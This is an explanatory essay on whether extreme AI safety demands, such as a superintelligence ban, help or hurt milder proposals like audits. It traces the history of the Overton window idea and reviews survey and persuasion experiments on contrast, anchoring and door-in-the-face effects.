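# Overton window shifting and radical flank effects in AI safety demands

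## What are AI safety advocates demanding, and what is the dispute about?

The Overton window, named after the American think-tank analyst Joseph Overton, is the range of policies that politicians can support at a given time without serious political damage. Campaigners often invoke it to explain why they ask for more than they expect to get. They reason that a very large demand moves the window, so that smaller demands that used to look extreme fall inside it. Sociologists have a related idea, the radical flank effect, in which a movement's extreme groups change how outsiders treat its more acceptable groups, for better or worse.

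AI safety advocates have argued about both ideas since 2023. They all fear that AI could do harm on a very large scale, up to human extinction, but they ask governments for different things. Some want the developers of frontier AI (currently the most capable general-purpose models) to disclose what they are doing, submit to outside audits and pay for damage. Others want to stop work on those models or ban superintelligence, which would, in the words of the Future of Life Institute's *Statement on Superintelligence*, "significantly outperform all humans on essentially all cognitive tasks". The dispute is over whether the people who ask for a ban help or hurt those who ask for audits.

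### From audits to a ban

Disclosure, audits and liability make up the mild end of the range, and several American states already have laws of this type. California's SB 53, which the governor signed in 2025, obliges the largest developers to publish their safety frameworks and report critical safety incidents. In September 2026 the lead sponsors of three state laws on frontier AI put out *A Joint Statement of State Legislative Sponsors of Frontier AI Safety Laws* (2026), where they described AI agents "hacking companies in the real world" as a warning shot. Advocates had asked for this and more some years before. The Future of Life Institute, in *Pause Giant AI Experiments* (2023), listed "a robust auditing and certification ecosystem" and "liability for AI-caused harm" among the minimum that AI governance should include. (Hardly anyone remembers the letter for that paragraph, since its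 headline was a halt to the training of the largest models.)

Licensing is a stronger measure than auditing because a developer who cannot get a licence has to stop. Encode Justice and the Future of Life Institute endorsed a "tiered federal licensing regime" in *AI Licensing for a Better Future*, an open letter to congressional leaders dated 25 October 2023. The regime would cover general-purpose AI and risky uses of narrower systems, with the strictest scrutiny for the most capable models. Senators Blumenthal, a Democrat, and Hawley, a Republican, had proposed something similar.

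Under a conditional pause, development continues until a model reaches an agreed level of danger, for instance by passing a test of whether it can copy itself and keep running without human help. The developer must then stop, and may resume only after showing that the risk is under control. Supporters like that nobody has to give up anything they are already doing. Critics reply that treaties take years to negotiate, so a government that waits for the trigger before negotiating will be too late. Much of the disagreement is about timing. In early 2023, OpenAI wrote that "at some point" it might be important to get independent review before training new systems. The Future of Life Institute quoted this in its pause letter and replied, "That point is now."

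More than 1,200 employees of the leading AI companies moved part of the way towards a conditional pause on 28 July 2026, when they signed an open letter called "Pacing the Frontier". Its core request, which the software developer Simon Willison quoted on his blog, is that the US government support joint work between countries on the technical means and institutions "needed to deliberately pace the frontier" as AI development becomes automated. The signatories asked for the means to carry out a stop or a pause but, as The Decoder pointed out in *Frontier AI developers urge international coordination to pace automated research*, not for the stop or pause itself. Joe Carlsmith, who works at Anthropic but was writing for himself, calls this sort of preparation "building the brakes". He finds the case for it strong, though he has doubts about many ways of using the brakes.

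In a March 2023 open letter, the Future of Life Institute called on all AI labs to "immediately pause for at least 6 months" the training of systems "more powerful than GPT-4", then OpenAI's newest model. The proposed pause did not depend on any trigger. It was to be public and verifiable, and if the labs could not arrange it quickly, governments should "institute a moratorium". The labs were to use the time to write shared safety protocols with outside experts. The institute said it was not asking for a pause on AI development in general. The letter drew more than 31,000 signatures.

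PauseAI, a volunteer movement that Joep Meindertsma founded in 2023, dropped the time limit. In its proposal of 9 October 2024, PauseAI (2024) asked for a pause on training models beyond GPT-4's level "until we know how to build them safely" and can keep them under democratic control. Inspectors could check the limit, which covered models with more than 10¹² parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model), more than 10²⁵ floating-point operations of training compute, or capabilities expected to exceed GPT-4's. An international agency would approve large training runs under a treaty signed by every UN member. The group also accepted that people may never work out how to make such systems safe, in which case "we should never allow training of such systems". By the version of 4 February 2025, PauseAI (2025) was asking for a "temporary pause" on "the most powerful general AI systems". The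 word "temporary" softens the demand, but the condition for lifting the pause is the same, so whether it ever ends depends on a scientific problem that nobody has solved.

The most far-reaching demand is a ban on superintelligence. On 22 October 2025, the Future of Life Institute released a statement calling for "a prohibition on the development of superintelligence" until there is "broad scientific consensus that it will be done safely and controllably" and "strong public buy-in". Its backers were an unusual mix that included Prince Harry, the right-wing strategist Steve Bannon and the AI pioneer Geoffrey Hinton (Bloomberg, *Prince Harry, Geoffrey Hinton Call for AI Superintelligence Ban*, 2025). More than 70,000 people have since signed.

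The statement contains no thresholds and no enforcement scheme. Max Tegmark, the institute's president, defended the omission in *Which side of the AI safety community are you in?* (2025), arguing that experts and legislators work out the wording of a law after the political will for it has formed. An OpenAI employee replied under his post that there is no agreed definition of superintelligence, or of how working on it differs from working on AI, and that a prohibition would probably drive development into secrecy. The objection is serious because, although a ban on superintelligence sounds narrower than a halt and on paper leaves ordinary models alone, someone has to decide which training runs it forbids.

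The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a Berkeley non-profit that has warned about superintelligence for longer than almost anyone, gave an answer in the draft treaty that MIRI published on 18 November 2025. Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025), in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, propose in Article I that each party "does not develop, deploy, or seek to develop or deploy artificial superintelligence". They define it as AI so far beyond human ability that it could "plan and successfully execute the destruction of humanity". Because nobody knows which step would produce such a thing, the parties would also give up activities that "materially advance toward ASI". In practice that means:

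- no training run above 10²⁴ operations, and inspectors on site for any run above 10²²;
- no further training of existing models above 10²³ operations;
- all clusters of more than 16 top-end AI chips (about $500,000 worth of hardware in 2025) in monitored facilities;
- restrictions on research into better training methods and more efficient chips.

The agreement MIRI's staff propose for enforcing a superintelligence ban would cap training compute at a tenth of the limit PauseAI proposed in 2024 and somewhat below the compute used for DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese model from early 2025. The ban therefore includes an indefinite halt to frontier AI and goes beyond it. MIRI's staff expect the halt to last "potentially decades". They would allow signatories to use sanctions against states that try to build superintelligence and, if all else fails, targeted cyber or military force. They also concede that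 the political will for such an agreement does not exist.

Stop AI, a group that activists in Oakland, California, formed in 2024, asks governments to "permanently ban the development of smarter-than-human AI". Readers who discussed Tegmark's post disagreed over how much a permanent ban differs from one that lasts until the technology is safe. Several thought that both positions would require the same action for the next decade or so, since the racing has to stop first either way.

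### Moderates and radicals, agenda and tactics

In research on social movements, moderates are the groups whose demands and methods outsiders see as more acceptable. A radical flank is a group in the same movement whose demands or methods outsiders see as more extreme. Both labels depend on outsiders' views, so they change with the audience.

To most companies building large models in 2023, the six-month pause was a radical idea. Eliezer Yudkowsky, who co-founded MIRI, refused to sign the open letter proposing it because he thought it was "asking for too little to solve it", as he wrote in TIME a week later. Licensing gets a similarly mixed reception, though from different critics. An industry lobbyist would have called a licensing system heavy-handed, while Sarah Myers West of the AI Now Institute, which focuses on the power of technology companies, told The Verge that it might become a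 "superficial checkbox exercise" that lets companies carry on without real liability (*The Senate's hearing on AI regulation was dangerously friendly*).

Which demands count as radical also changes over time. By late July 2026, Axios reported in *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* that Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, had discussed the "need" to slow AI development. The blogger Zvi wrote in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter* that OpenAI and Anthropic had both endorsed the "Pacing the Frontier" letter. The phrasing still mattered a good deal. Fortune (2026) called the letter's language careful and slightly vague, and guessed that the signatories had the political climate in Washington in mind.

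The Future of Life Institute is hard to classify as simply moderate or radical. It asked for a halt in March 2023, licensing in October 2023, and a prohibition in 2025. A senator's aide who met its staff in the autumn of 2023 might have considered it moderate, while a reporter who first heard of it through Prince Harry would not. Groups also disagree with outsiders about where they stand. In *Existential AI safety needs an effective social movement. PauseAI is building it*, PauseAI members da Rui and Fournes expect most readers to see their group as rebels because it holds protests. They call those protests "mainstream-coded" and say the rebel role belongs to others, "radical activists that stretch the Overton window".

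A radical agenda is a set of extreme goals, while radical tactics are extreme methods, such as blockades, property damage or violence. Either can occur without the other. For example, someone could chain herself to a company's doors to demand an annual transparency report, and someone else could ask for a worldwide ban on superintelligence in a policy paper.

Much AI safety advocacy takes the form of footnoted documents. MIRI's proposed agreement, probably the most far-reaching demand in the field, comes with article-by-article commentary on its precedents in nuclear arms control. The Future of Life Institute collects signatures. The *March to Stop Superintelligence* in Washington calls for a treaty banning superintelligence. The campaign behind it, If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies, is named after a book by Yudkowsky and his MIRI colleague Nate Soares. PauseAI's staff write to legislators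 and hold conferences, and they have promised to publicly disown anyone who advocates violence. Their London protest, which they describe as the largest in AI safety so far, had 300 participants. According to UnHerd's *Inside the AI resistance* (2026), the movement has traditionally worked from the inside, with labs, think tanks and governments, partly out of concern about being taken seriously.

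Stop AI is the clearest exception, radical in both respects, though its declared method is non-violent civil disobedience. In *Why Stop AI is barricading OpenAI* (2024), one of its organisers announced that members would sit down in front of the company's entrance gate on 21 October, and stressed that they would do so peacefully. According to Wikipedia's entry on *Stop AI*, police have arrested some members for blocking OpenAI's doors, and the group later expelled a co-founder whom another leader accused of punching him.

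Research on other movements applies only partly to AI safety. Researchers have mostly studied whether radical tactics, such as blockades or riots, reduce support for peaceful campaigners, while AI safety advocates mostly disagree about radical demands that people make politely.

### Contrast and assimilation

Suppose a state legislator meets two delegations. In the morning, campaigners ask her to endorse an international ban on superintelligence, with a halt to all large training runs. In the afternoon, a policy group asks her to sponsor a bill requiring AI developers to hire outside auditors. Both tell her that advanced AI could kill a very large number of people.

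The legislator might judge the audit bill to be milder because she has seen it beside the ban, an effect psychologists call contrast. Compulsory audits might have struck her as a heavy burden on a new industry the day before, but now they look like a modest step that lets her reject the ban without seeming to ignore the danger. If enough legislators respond this way, moderates gain support, money or concessions because the radicals exist, which is a positive radical flank effect.

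Or she might judge the audit bill to be more extreme because she associates it with the ban, which is assimilation. The afternoon's visitors use the same vocabulary as the morning's and cite some of the same scientists. She concludes that audits are the first step for people who want to shut AI down, and she doesn't support the bill. Moderates losing support, money or influence in this way is called a negative radical flank effect. Tegmark's experience suggests one way it could happen. Most people he meets, including top decision-makers, assume that everyone is either for AI or against it, and a legislator who assumes this will put both delegations in the same group.

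A ban proposal may also alarm AI companies and their allies into organising against the whole field. This response, known as counter-mobilisation, can defeat the audit bill even if the legislator likes it. Carlsmith lists backlash and polarisation without any gain in safety among the ways efforts to restrain AI could do net harm.

Contrast is more likely if she sees the two proposals as rivals, and assimilation if she sees them as stages of one plan. The advocates' documents support either reading. In the *Summary* (2026) of its draft treaty, MIRI says it does not expect countries to get there "from a standing start" and sketches a gradual route. In the first stage, the United States and China would promise not to use AI for purposes such as attacking critical infrastructure, begin tracking AI chips domestically, and agree to limited transparency and information sharing. An opponent of the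 audit bill could cite that passage in committee as proof that audits lead to a treaty. A supporter could answer that people who want no treaty have also asked for transparency, and that the bill goes no further than audits.

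## Where did the Overton window idea come from, and what did Overton claim?

Some campaigners justify very large demands by citing the Overton window, an idea Joseph Overton developed to reassure donors. Overton was an engineer at Dow Chemical in Midland, Michigan. He volunteered as a fundraiser for the Mackinac Center, a new free-market think tank in the same town, and joined its staff in 1992. Potential donors asked him why they should fund a think tank, which has no votes in the legislature, instead of a politician.

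In the mid-1990s, Overton argued that politicians can only pass what the public is ready for, and that a think tank can change what the public is ready for. His colleague Joseph Lehman, now president of the Mackinac Center, recalled on its podcast that Overton made a cardboard mock-up of a brochure with a sliding window in it. Readers would have moved the window along a list of policies to see which ones a politician could enact at a given time. The brochure cost too much to produce. Overton called his idea the "window of political possibilities", and his colleagues put his name on it only after he died.

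### The original model

Overton's model starts with a list of the policies that someone might propose on one issue. He ordered them by how far the government intervenes, and he drew the list vertically, with the freest option at the top, so that nobody would mistake it for the left-right spectrum. Tax is the easiest case because rates already run from 0 to 100 per cent. The Mackinac Center usually uses schooling as its example. At the top of that list the government has no policy on school attendance, and at the bottom every child must attend a federally controlled school. Vouchers, home schooling and charter schools (publicly funded but independently run) come in between. AI policy would fit on such a list too, with safety advocates' demands running downwards from disclosure rules to a ban on superintelligence. Because the list leaves out how people campaign for policies, the model covers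 radical agendas but not radical tactics.

The window is the range of neighbouring policies on the list that the public accepts at any one time. Politicians who stay inside it are fairly safe. Lehman (2009) wrote that those who step outside are either leaders with a rare ability to shift the window by themselves or people inviting a very tough re-election campaign. Russell (2006), a former summer intern who wrote the centre's first article on the window for general readers, took the reasoning from public choice theory, a branch of economics that assumes politicians are as self-interested as anyone else. A legislator may privately think a policy outside the window is best for her state, but she will probably still vote against it to keep her seat.

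The window can move, widen or shrink. In Lehman's account, "policy change follows political change, which itself follows social change", so shifts start with the public, and politicians mostly react. His example is Prohibition, where a social movement was strong enough to get alcohol banned but not to keep it banned. Russell describes how both edges of the window moved in Michigan. In the 1980s, a politician there could suggest small changes to home schooling rules but could not seriously consider charter schools. By 2006, charter schools were well established, and politicians would have been unwise to propose new restrictions on home schooling.

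On this model, a group whose preferred policy lies outside the window should persuade voters before it lobbies. Lehman, interviewed for On the Media's *How Fringe Ideas Become Policy*, compared the legislature to the last five yards of a football field. Spectators who watch only those yards see who scores but miss the play further up the field that made the score possible. He believes think tanks have the most influence on that earlier play.

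That is a sensible picture of politics, but it is hard to test. Virtually no politician endorses the policies at the two ends of the Mackinac Center's list. The Center infers from this that those policies lie outside the window, but it also explains the lack of endorsement by saying that they lie outside the window. Lehman's exceptions make the reasoning more circular. A politician who backs an outlandish policy counts as a leader who shifted the window if she wins, and as out of touch if she loses. Opinion polls could avoid this circularity because they measure acceptance separately from what politicians do, but neither Lehman nor Russell gives a threshold of support at which a policy enters the window.

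The supporting evidence is mostly success stories from Michigan, told by people who campaigned for the policies. Lehman's favourite is the state's right-to-work law, which stopped unions from requiring workers to pay them. He says it was unthinkable when the centre opened in 1987, and it later passed. Democrats repealed it in 2023, and Lehman replied that polls still showed the public on his side. He may be right about the polls, but then the legislature acted against public opinion, which should rarely happen under his model. On school choice, Laura Marsh of The New Republic told On the Media that it would be "kind of absurd" to give Overton all the credit, when Michigan already had powerful advocates such as Betsy DeVos.

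Other critics doubt that there is a single window. Marsh argued in The New Republic in 2016 that Republican and Democratic voters each had their own range of acceptable policies, with no national range left. The internet scholar Clay Shirky, quoted that year in McCutcheon's *How Trump and Sanders broke the Overton window*, thought the limit came from politicians, who were willing to discuss less than the public wanted to hear. If Shirky is right, a policy can be popular and still look extreme because nobody in office will mention it.

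### From a training course to Glenn Beck

Overton died on 30 June 2003, aged 43, when his ultralight aircraft crashed. Lehman built a presentation around the idea and taught it to visiting staff from other think tanks. In April 2006, one of them, the Republican blogger Joshua Treviño, wrote about it from his hotel room the night he learned of it, as Lehman recalled for the Mackinac Center (2023). Lehman estimates that the audience for the idea grew from several dozen people a year to hundreds or thousands a day.

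Treviño's post also listed the stages that now accompany most explanations of the window. He wrote that an idea on its way to becoming law goes through roughly six: unthinkable, radical, acceptable, sensible, popular, and policy. Russell's essay, published that January, doesn't include these stages. They seem to have first appeared in print in Treviño's post, although he may have picked them up at the training.

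People tend to merge the ladder with Overton's list, but the two measure different things. The list ranks policies by how much the government does, and the ladder ranks them by how readily people accept them. School vouchers always sat near the free end of the list. On the ladder, according to Treviño, they climbed from radical to acceptable. (He admitted that they had been "soundly defeated" in Michigan all the same, so an acceptable idea can still lose.)

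Whoever draws up the list also has a good deal of discretion. Treviño's version, which he credited to Overton, put at the bottom a state that takes children from their parents and raises them as janissaries, the slave soldiers of the Ottoman sultans. A home-schooling progressive who reposted the piece on Daily Kos, a left-wing blog, disputed the top end, objecting that a country without public schools would not be free at all.

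Glenn Beck, then a Fox television host, brought the term to a much larger audience in November 2009. He told viewers that "politicians move the window", and Lehman corrected him within days, saying this was "a rare and special case". Beck's thriller *The Overton Window* came out the next year and sold 329,000 copies in six months. By 2016 journalists were using the term to explain Donald Trump, Bernie Sanders and Brexit. The Mackinac Center (2025) has since collected a remark in GQ about the Overton window of men's footwear, as well as uses by Elon Musk and Vice President JD Vance.

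### The popular version

In December 2015 Rachel Maddow, a left-leaning television host, told her viewers that the way to move the window is to "advocate super-extreme positions", so that slightly less extreme ones look moderate by contrast. Lehman told On the Media that this was a misunderstanding of the concept, which is "not a negotiating technique."

A 2019 New York Times article, which Pulse Uganda republished as *How the politically unthinkable can become mainstream*, blames Beck's novel for the misconception. One of the novel's characters gives the popular version, explaining that the plotters propose a "false extreme" at both ends so that the choices in the middle look moderate. His example is airport security, where the far end includes strip searches and stun bracelets for every passenger. But the idea was already circulating four years before the novel. In May 2006, the Daily Kos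 diarist who reposted Treviño's piece commented that when Republicans bring radicalism into public debate, "whatever used to be radical within this context becomes moderate by comparison".

Treviño had not written that. In the passages the diarist quotes, he says that think tanks introduce ideas and normalise them, which is close to what Lehman taught. But he emailed the diarist to say that the post had got it "pretty much right", with the caveats that the concept was an old one and that the method created political possibilities but did not in itself win elections. In a Daily Kos post of August 2007, Joe Brewer of the Rockridge Institute, a progressive think tank, attributed the popular version to Overton himself. Brewer described one group promoting an extreme policy while another, in concert with it, takes a more "moderate" position, which is the positive radical flank effect used as a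 deliberate plan. He thought it was a poor plan because people do not all shift their opinions together and exposure to an extreme view is only one of many causes.

The popular version seems to have developed on the left as a theory of how the right was winning, and some activists then adopted it as their own strategy. Sean McElwee, who campaigned to abolish the US immigration enforcement agency, ICE, told On the Media that once abolition became a mainstream position among Democrats, he would add a demand for reparations for detainees, and when that became centrist, he would think of a demand further left. He warned that none of this would work without organised people protesting in the streets.

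Matthew Yglesias, in Slow Boring's *The myth of the Overton Window*, calls the popular version of the Overton window a "mutant" strain. In the original, campaigners want their idea enacted and try to convince people that it is good. In the mutant version, they promote an extreme idea, whether or not it is any good, to make something else look reasonable. He quotes an activist handbook, *Beautiful Trouble*, which advises people who want a public health insurance option to promote those pushing for a fully public system. He does think Joe Biden's 2020 health plan came to seem moderate largely because Bernie Sanders had argued for something bigger, but he adds that Sanders's plan was a reasonable one that other countries already had.

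The two versions also predict different outcomes. Suppose a campaign for a ban on superintelligence goes on for five years. If it succeeds in the way Lehman describes, more people come to support the ban, and politicians follow them. Compulsory audits might gain no support, and might even come to look inadequate, since Russell notes that policies can drop out of the window when it moves away from them. On the popular version, support for audits would rise even if the ban stayed as unpopular as ever. Polls can distinguish between these outcomes, and experiments can test whether an extreme proposal raises support for a milder one.

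Overton's version and the popular version also suit different campaigners. MIRI's staff want the treaty they have drafted, so Overton would have advised them to persuade the public to support it. Someone who privately wants only audits, and asks for a ban to get them, is relying on the popular version being true.

### How much of it is Overton's?

Overton seems to have published nothing about the window. Marsh wrote in The New Republic that Overton never put the idea on paper, but Lehman says he has Overton's longhand notes in a folder labelled "Shifting Windows". Lehman concedes that people had only these notes and his own slides and teaching to go on, with no "grand, underlying, academic theory" to consult, and he isn't surprised that so many got the idea wrong.

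Our knowledge of what Overton claimed comes largely from Lehman. He is well placed to know, as he worked beside Overton from 1995, and his account has stayed much the same since 2009. But he also runs an organisation that raised money with the idea, and he has an obvious reason to prefer the reading in which the window stands for honest persuasion. In Marsh's slightly different account, Overton thought it more effective to argue for a currently unthinkable idea than for small changes to an accepted one. This would make him an advocate of bold demands, but still for Lehman's reason, that a well-argued case makes the bold idea itself look normal. No one who knew him credits him with the contrast trick.

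Lehman has complained about the misuse for years. His Daily Wire article, *The Overton Window*, is subtitled "The Most Misunderstood Concept In Politics". He likes to say that the window explains change as gravity explains falling, and that gravity is not there for dropping pianos on people's heads (or anvils, when he spoke to the New York Times). The comparison may concede more than he meant, since a piano dropped on someone does fall. Although the Times article calls the window "a description, not a tactic", the Mackinac Center openly uses it to promote its own policies. Lehman's objection is narrower, since he is happy for people to shift the window on purpose if they do it by arguing for what they want.

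Parts of the model predate Overton's work. Russell traces its view of politicians to James Buchanan and Gordon Tullock's *The Calculus of Consent* (1962), the founding work of public choice theory. He also quotes the economist Milton Friedman, who wrote in 1982 that his side's task was to keep alternatives alive "until the politically impossible becomes politically inevitable". Lehman summarizes the purpose of think tanks in almost the same words.

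The media scholar Daniel Hallin described a similar idea in *The Uncensored War* (1986), a study of how journalists covered Vietnam. He divided political opinion into three spheres. Journalists present views in the sphere of consensus without an opposing voice, report both sides in the sphere of legitimate controversy, and ignore or ridicule views in the sphere of deviance. The boundaries of these spheres, like those of Overton's window, move with public opinion. But Hallin was describing how reporters decide what to cover, while Overton was describing how politicians decide what to support. Russell does not list Hallin among Overton's sources.

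Hallin's scheme raises a problem for the popular version that Overton's list does not. An extreme demand can make a milder one look moderate only if people hear about the extreme demand from someone who takes it seriously enough to compare the two. Reporters who place a demand in the sphere of deviance may ignore it, or mention it only to mock it and the people who made it.

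## Does an extreme proposal make a milder one look reasonable?

Survey experiments are the simplest test of the popular version of the Overton window. Reporters can ignore an extreme demand, but researchers can show it directly to respondents, with no activist group or protest attached. The results apply only to radical agendas, not radical tactics, because respondents never learn how anyone campaigned for the proposals they read.

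### Policies side by side

Six experiments in a single 2017 paper tested on Americans whether an extreme proposal makes a milder one look reasonable. The paper's motto comes from a 2006 post on Daily Kos: "You win policy debates by crafting arguments for extreme positions". All respondents saw two mainstream policies on an issue, one moderately liberal and one moderately conservative. Some also saw an extreme liberal or extreme conservative policy, and in the last two experiments another group saw both. Respondents ranked the policies and rated how liberal or conservative each one was.

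The extreme policy made the mainstream policy on its own side look more centrist, and support for the mainstream policy rose even though respondents' own positions on the issue did not change. The popular version predicts this result, but Lehman's does not.

The result makes sense if people choose whichever policy seems closest to their own position. Suppose a scale runs from 0 (no rules for AI) to 10 (a worldwide ban on superintelligence), with numbers invented for illustration. A voter at 4 places voluntary company promises at 2 and compulsory audits at 6.5. The promises are 2 points away from her and the audits 2.5, so she prefers the promises. After she is shown the ban, audits seem more like a 5.5 to her. That is only 1.5 points away, so she switches to audits, although her own position is still 4.

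Assimilation would have the opposite effect. If the ban made audits look like a 7.5, they would be 3.5 points from her and she would oppose them more firmly. A voter at 0 prefers the promises in every case. Extreme proposals can therefore sway only people who were already fairly close to switching. According to the 2017 paper, a sample of only strong liberals or only strong conservatives should show no effect.

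These were short, artificial encounters. Some respondents came from Amazon's Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small paid tasks where liberals are overrepresented, and others from a YouGov survey for Stanford University. The effects differed in size between the two samples, perhaps because of the respondents' politics or because the Mechanical Turk workers read more attentively. More importantly, respondents saw the extreme policy without hearing anyone argue over it. In a real debate over an audit bill, opponents would tell voters that audits lead to a ban, and voters would have to decide whether to believe them.

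*The Interdependence of Perceived Ideological Positions* reports the same perception effect in Israel, with politicians instead of policies. In three survey experiments, voters consistently saw a candidate as more centrist when a more extreme candidate appeared next to him on the spectrum. This supports the effect in another country and party system, though a candidate who looks more centrist does not automatically win more votes.

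### Who pays for the extreme proposal?

Voters tend to punish politicians who put forward extreme proposals. Amsalem and Zoizner (*The Causal Effect of Candidate Extremity on Citizens’ Preferences*) ran conjoint experiments with 2,006 people in the United States and 1,999 in Israel. Respondents judged invented candidates whose characteristics varied at random, so the researchers could estimate how much support each characteristic added or removed. Some candidates proposed radical solutions to social problems, and some spoke in a rigid, dogmatic way.

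Amsalem and Zoizner found that being extreme reduced a candidate's support by 16 percentage points on average. Extreme positions and an extreme style both reduced support, and people penalised candidates from their own party too. A politician who calls for a ban on superintelligence in measured language should therefore still expect to lose some support because of the position itself.

This does not contradict the 2017 result. A senator who proposes a ban could lose support and still make a colleague's audit bill look sensible. That suits a movement in which different people make the extreme and moderate proposals better than it suits one organisation that makes both. The Future of Life Institute has asked for both licensing and a prohibition, so if the prohibition discredited it, its licensing proposal would suffer too. But Amsalem and Zoizner studied candidates for office. Advocacy groups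 do not stand for election, so they may be penalised less or in other ways, such as losing meetings.

The penalty may not be universal either. In an experiment with a representative sample in Turkey, respondents voted in a hypothetical election between candidates who differed on climate and defence. Candidates could increase their vote share by promising extreme policies, and how much voters cared about the issue mattered most. The theory behind the experiment is that voters have more at stake when candidates are far apart, so more of them vote. A candidate might then lose some moderate voters but still gain votes overall, if the issue is one people will turn out for.

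### Compromise and anchoring

Consumer research has found a similar "compromise effect", in which people become more likely to choose an option once it is the middle one. A shopper who would have bought the cheaper of two toasters may buy the more expensive one after the shop adds a luxury model. She need not think any better of that toaster, because the middle option is easy to justify to herself or others.

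The effect plausibly carries over to policy. A study from 1997 found that people reversed their preferences between government programmes when the set of options changed, but it described the programmes as lists of numbers, unlike the policies voters encounter. Shoppers can also compare three toasters side by side, whereas a legislator usually votes yes or no on one bill, with existing law as the only alternative. Compromise effects seem likelier earlier, when a committee is comparing several drafts and one of them is a ban. If no legislator has introduced the ban, the audit bill is the most extreme option the committee has to consider.

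Some critics think the popular version of the Overton window is a muddled account of anchoring, the tendency to rely too heavily on the first information one receives. *The Myth of the Overton Window*, an essay on the Center for New Liberalism's website that shares its title with Yglesias's article, makes this case with government spending. A programme costing $1.5 trillion would normally sound expensive, but it sounds cheap after someone has proposed one costing $40 trillion. The essay accepts that this strategy may work and objects mainly to calling it the Overton window.

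Anchoring is easiest to picture when proposals differ by a number. A few AI proposals do, such as the caps on training compute proposed by MIRI and PauseAI. But an audit and a ban are different kinds of policy, and no single number connects them. People also vary in how readily they accept an anchor. *The unthinking or confident extremist* (Brandt, Evans and Crawford, 2015) found that political extremists were more likely than moderates to reject anchors supplied by the experimenters. If that holds for policy debates, anchoring would work best on people without strong views, probably most of the public on AI, and worst on committed opponents of regulation.

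### The door in the face

Other defenders of very large demands see them as a bargaining tactic. They expect a refusal and hope it will make the next, smaller request harder to refuse. Psychologists call this the door-in-the-face technique. Unlike most ideas in this debate, it has been tested in experiments for half a century.

Robert Cialdini and his colleagues published the classic study in 1975. The psychologist Oliver Genschow describes it in *Do Social Psychology Findings Persist Over Time*, written for the Society for Personality and Social Psychology. Experimenters stopped 72 students at Arizona State University and asked them to take a group of young delinquents to the zoo for two hours. A third of those who heard only this request agreed. Experimenters first asked others to work with young people at a detention centre every week for at least two years. After refusing, 54 per cent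 of this group agreed to the zoo trip. With about 24 students in each of three groups, the difference is roughly five people.

The original study was small. *Does social psychology persist over half a century* (Genschow, Westfal and colleagues, 2021) reports a replication with the same requests at the University of Cologne. The researchers approached 410 people, more than the 395 they had calculated they needed to detect an effect of the original size. Of those who had first refused the large request, 51.3 per cent agreed to the smaller one, a zoo trip, against 37.9 per cent of those who were asked only about the zoo trip. The difference was statistically significant, though not by a wide margin (p = .034). A third group heard a different small request before the zoo trip, and only 29.6 per cent of them agreed to the trip, so being asked twice does not by itself make people more likely to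 agree.

Genschow and colleagues take the results as support for Cialdini's explanation, which is reciprocity. When the requester asks for less, the other person feels that she should make a concession too. The sample was narrow: the participants were students, about three-quarters of them women, and all were willing to stop and talk to a stranger. The researchers also excluded anyone who agreed to the large request. That probably makes the estimate a little low, because people willing to give up two years would presumably have agreed to the zoo trip as well.

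The door-in-the-face technique has a small effect when results are pooled over many experiments. An early meta-analysis, *Sequential‐Request Persuasive Strategies*, put the correlation between using the technique and getting agreement at .15, even under the best conditions. The *50-Year review of the Door-in-the-Face message strategy* (2025) reports a correlation of .14 for what people say they will do (89 comparisons) and .08 for what they then do (53 comparisons). If about half of all people agree overall, a correlation of .14 means that roughly 57 per cent agree when the technique is used and 43 per cent when it is not. For actual behaviour, the split is 54 to 46. A 2012 analysis had found no statistically significant effect on behaviour. Campaigners should probably care more about the lower figure, since a legislator can sound supportive in a meeting without acting on it.

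Psychologists have also found that the effect grows with the size of the concession. Dropping from a ban on superintelligence to compulsory audits would be about as large a concession as anyone in AI policy could make, but nobody is making it. The people who ask for a ban keep asking for it, and the people who ask for audits never wanted a ban. A legislator who hears from both groups has received no concession, so she doesn't owe either of them one in return.

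The 2012 analysis found that it matters whether the same person makes both requests. When different organisations make them, a large first request can reduce agreement to the second. In an experiment reported in *To comply or not comply* (1975), some people first received a large request, some a small one and some none. A different public service organisation then asked them to answer 30 questions. Agreement was 33.3 per cent among people who had received no earlier request, 21.9 per cent among those who had received the large one and 51.9 per cent among those who had received the small one.

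The study's explanation is self-perception, the idea that people learn what they are like by watching what they do. Someone who has just refused a good cause concludes that she is not the sort of person who helps. A legislator who has publicly dismissed a ban on superintelligence might likewise come to see herself as someone who doesn't support regulating AI, and then reject the audit bill to stay consistent. This extrapolates from people answering questionnaires, and a legislator would have more reasons than they did for saying no. But the study's set-up, in which one organisation made a large request and another made a moderate one, is much closer to AI lobbying than Cialdini's was.

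Timing also works against the technique. In another field experiment, people refused a large request and then received a moderate one either immediately or 7 to 10 days later. After the delay, their refusal carried over to the moderate request. The early meta-analysis also found that the technique worked only with a brief delay, but the 2012 one found no significant difference, so the question is open. In politics, the gap between requests is usually months. The nearest thing to a door-in-the-face sequence in AI policy is probably the Future of Life Institute's move from calling for a pause in March 2023 to calling for licensing that October. The requester was the same, but the pause letter was addressed mainly to AI labs and the licensing letter to Congress. It is hard to believe that many senators felt they had refused the institute in March and owed it a concession in October.

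The door-in-the-face technique can backfire even when the same person makes both requests with no delay between them. Researchers at the University of Texas at Austin found that it could do so among less concrete thinkers, according to UT Austin News' *Popular ‘Door-in-the-Face’ Persuasion Strategy Can Sometimes Backfire, Study Shows* (2013). The article's example of an extreme request was a concrete one, a $500 donation.

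### How would anyone measure the window?

The experiments compare people who saw an extreme proposal with people who did not, but campaigners who say they shifted the Overton window have no such comparison. They usually point to a milder policy that passed after they demanded something bigger, and infer that the window moved.

The inference that a campaign for a ban made audits look reasonable is as circular as Lehman's account of politicians who back outlandish policies. If an audit bill passes in 2027, supporters of the ban can say their campaign brought audits inside the window, and if it fails, they can say the window has not moved far enough yet.

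An independent measure would therefore have to come before the vote. It would also have to test whether voters punish politicians for backing a policy, not just whether they support the policy, because voters may dislike a policy without punishing the politicians who back it. Amsalem and Zoizner's method could be adapted for this. Researchers could invent candidates who hold various positions on AI, from disclosure rules to a ban, and record how much support each position loses them. They would have to decide beforehand how large a loss counts as serious, perhaps five points, because a figure picked after seeing the results could be chosen to put the edge of the window in a preferred place.

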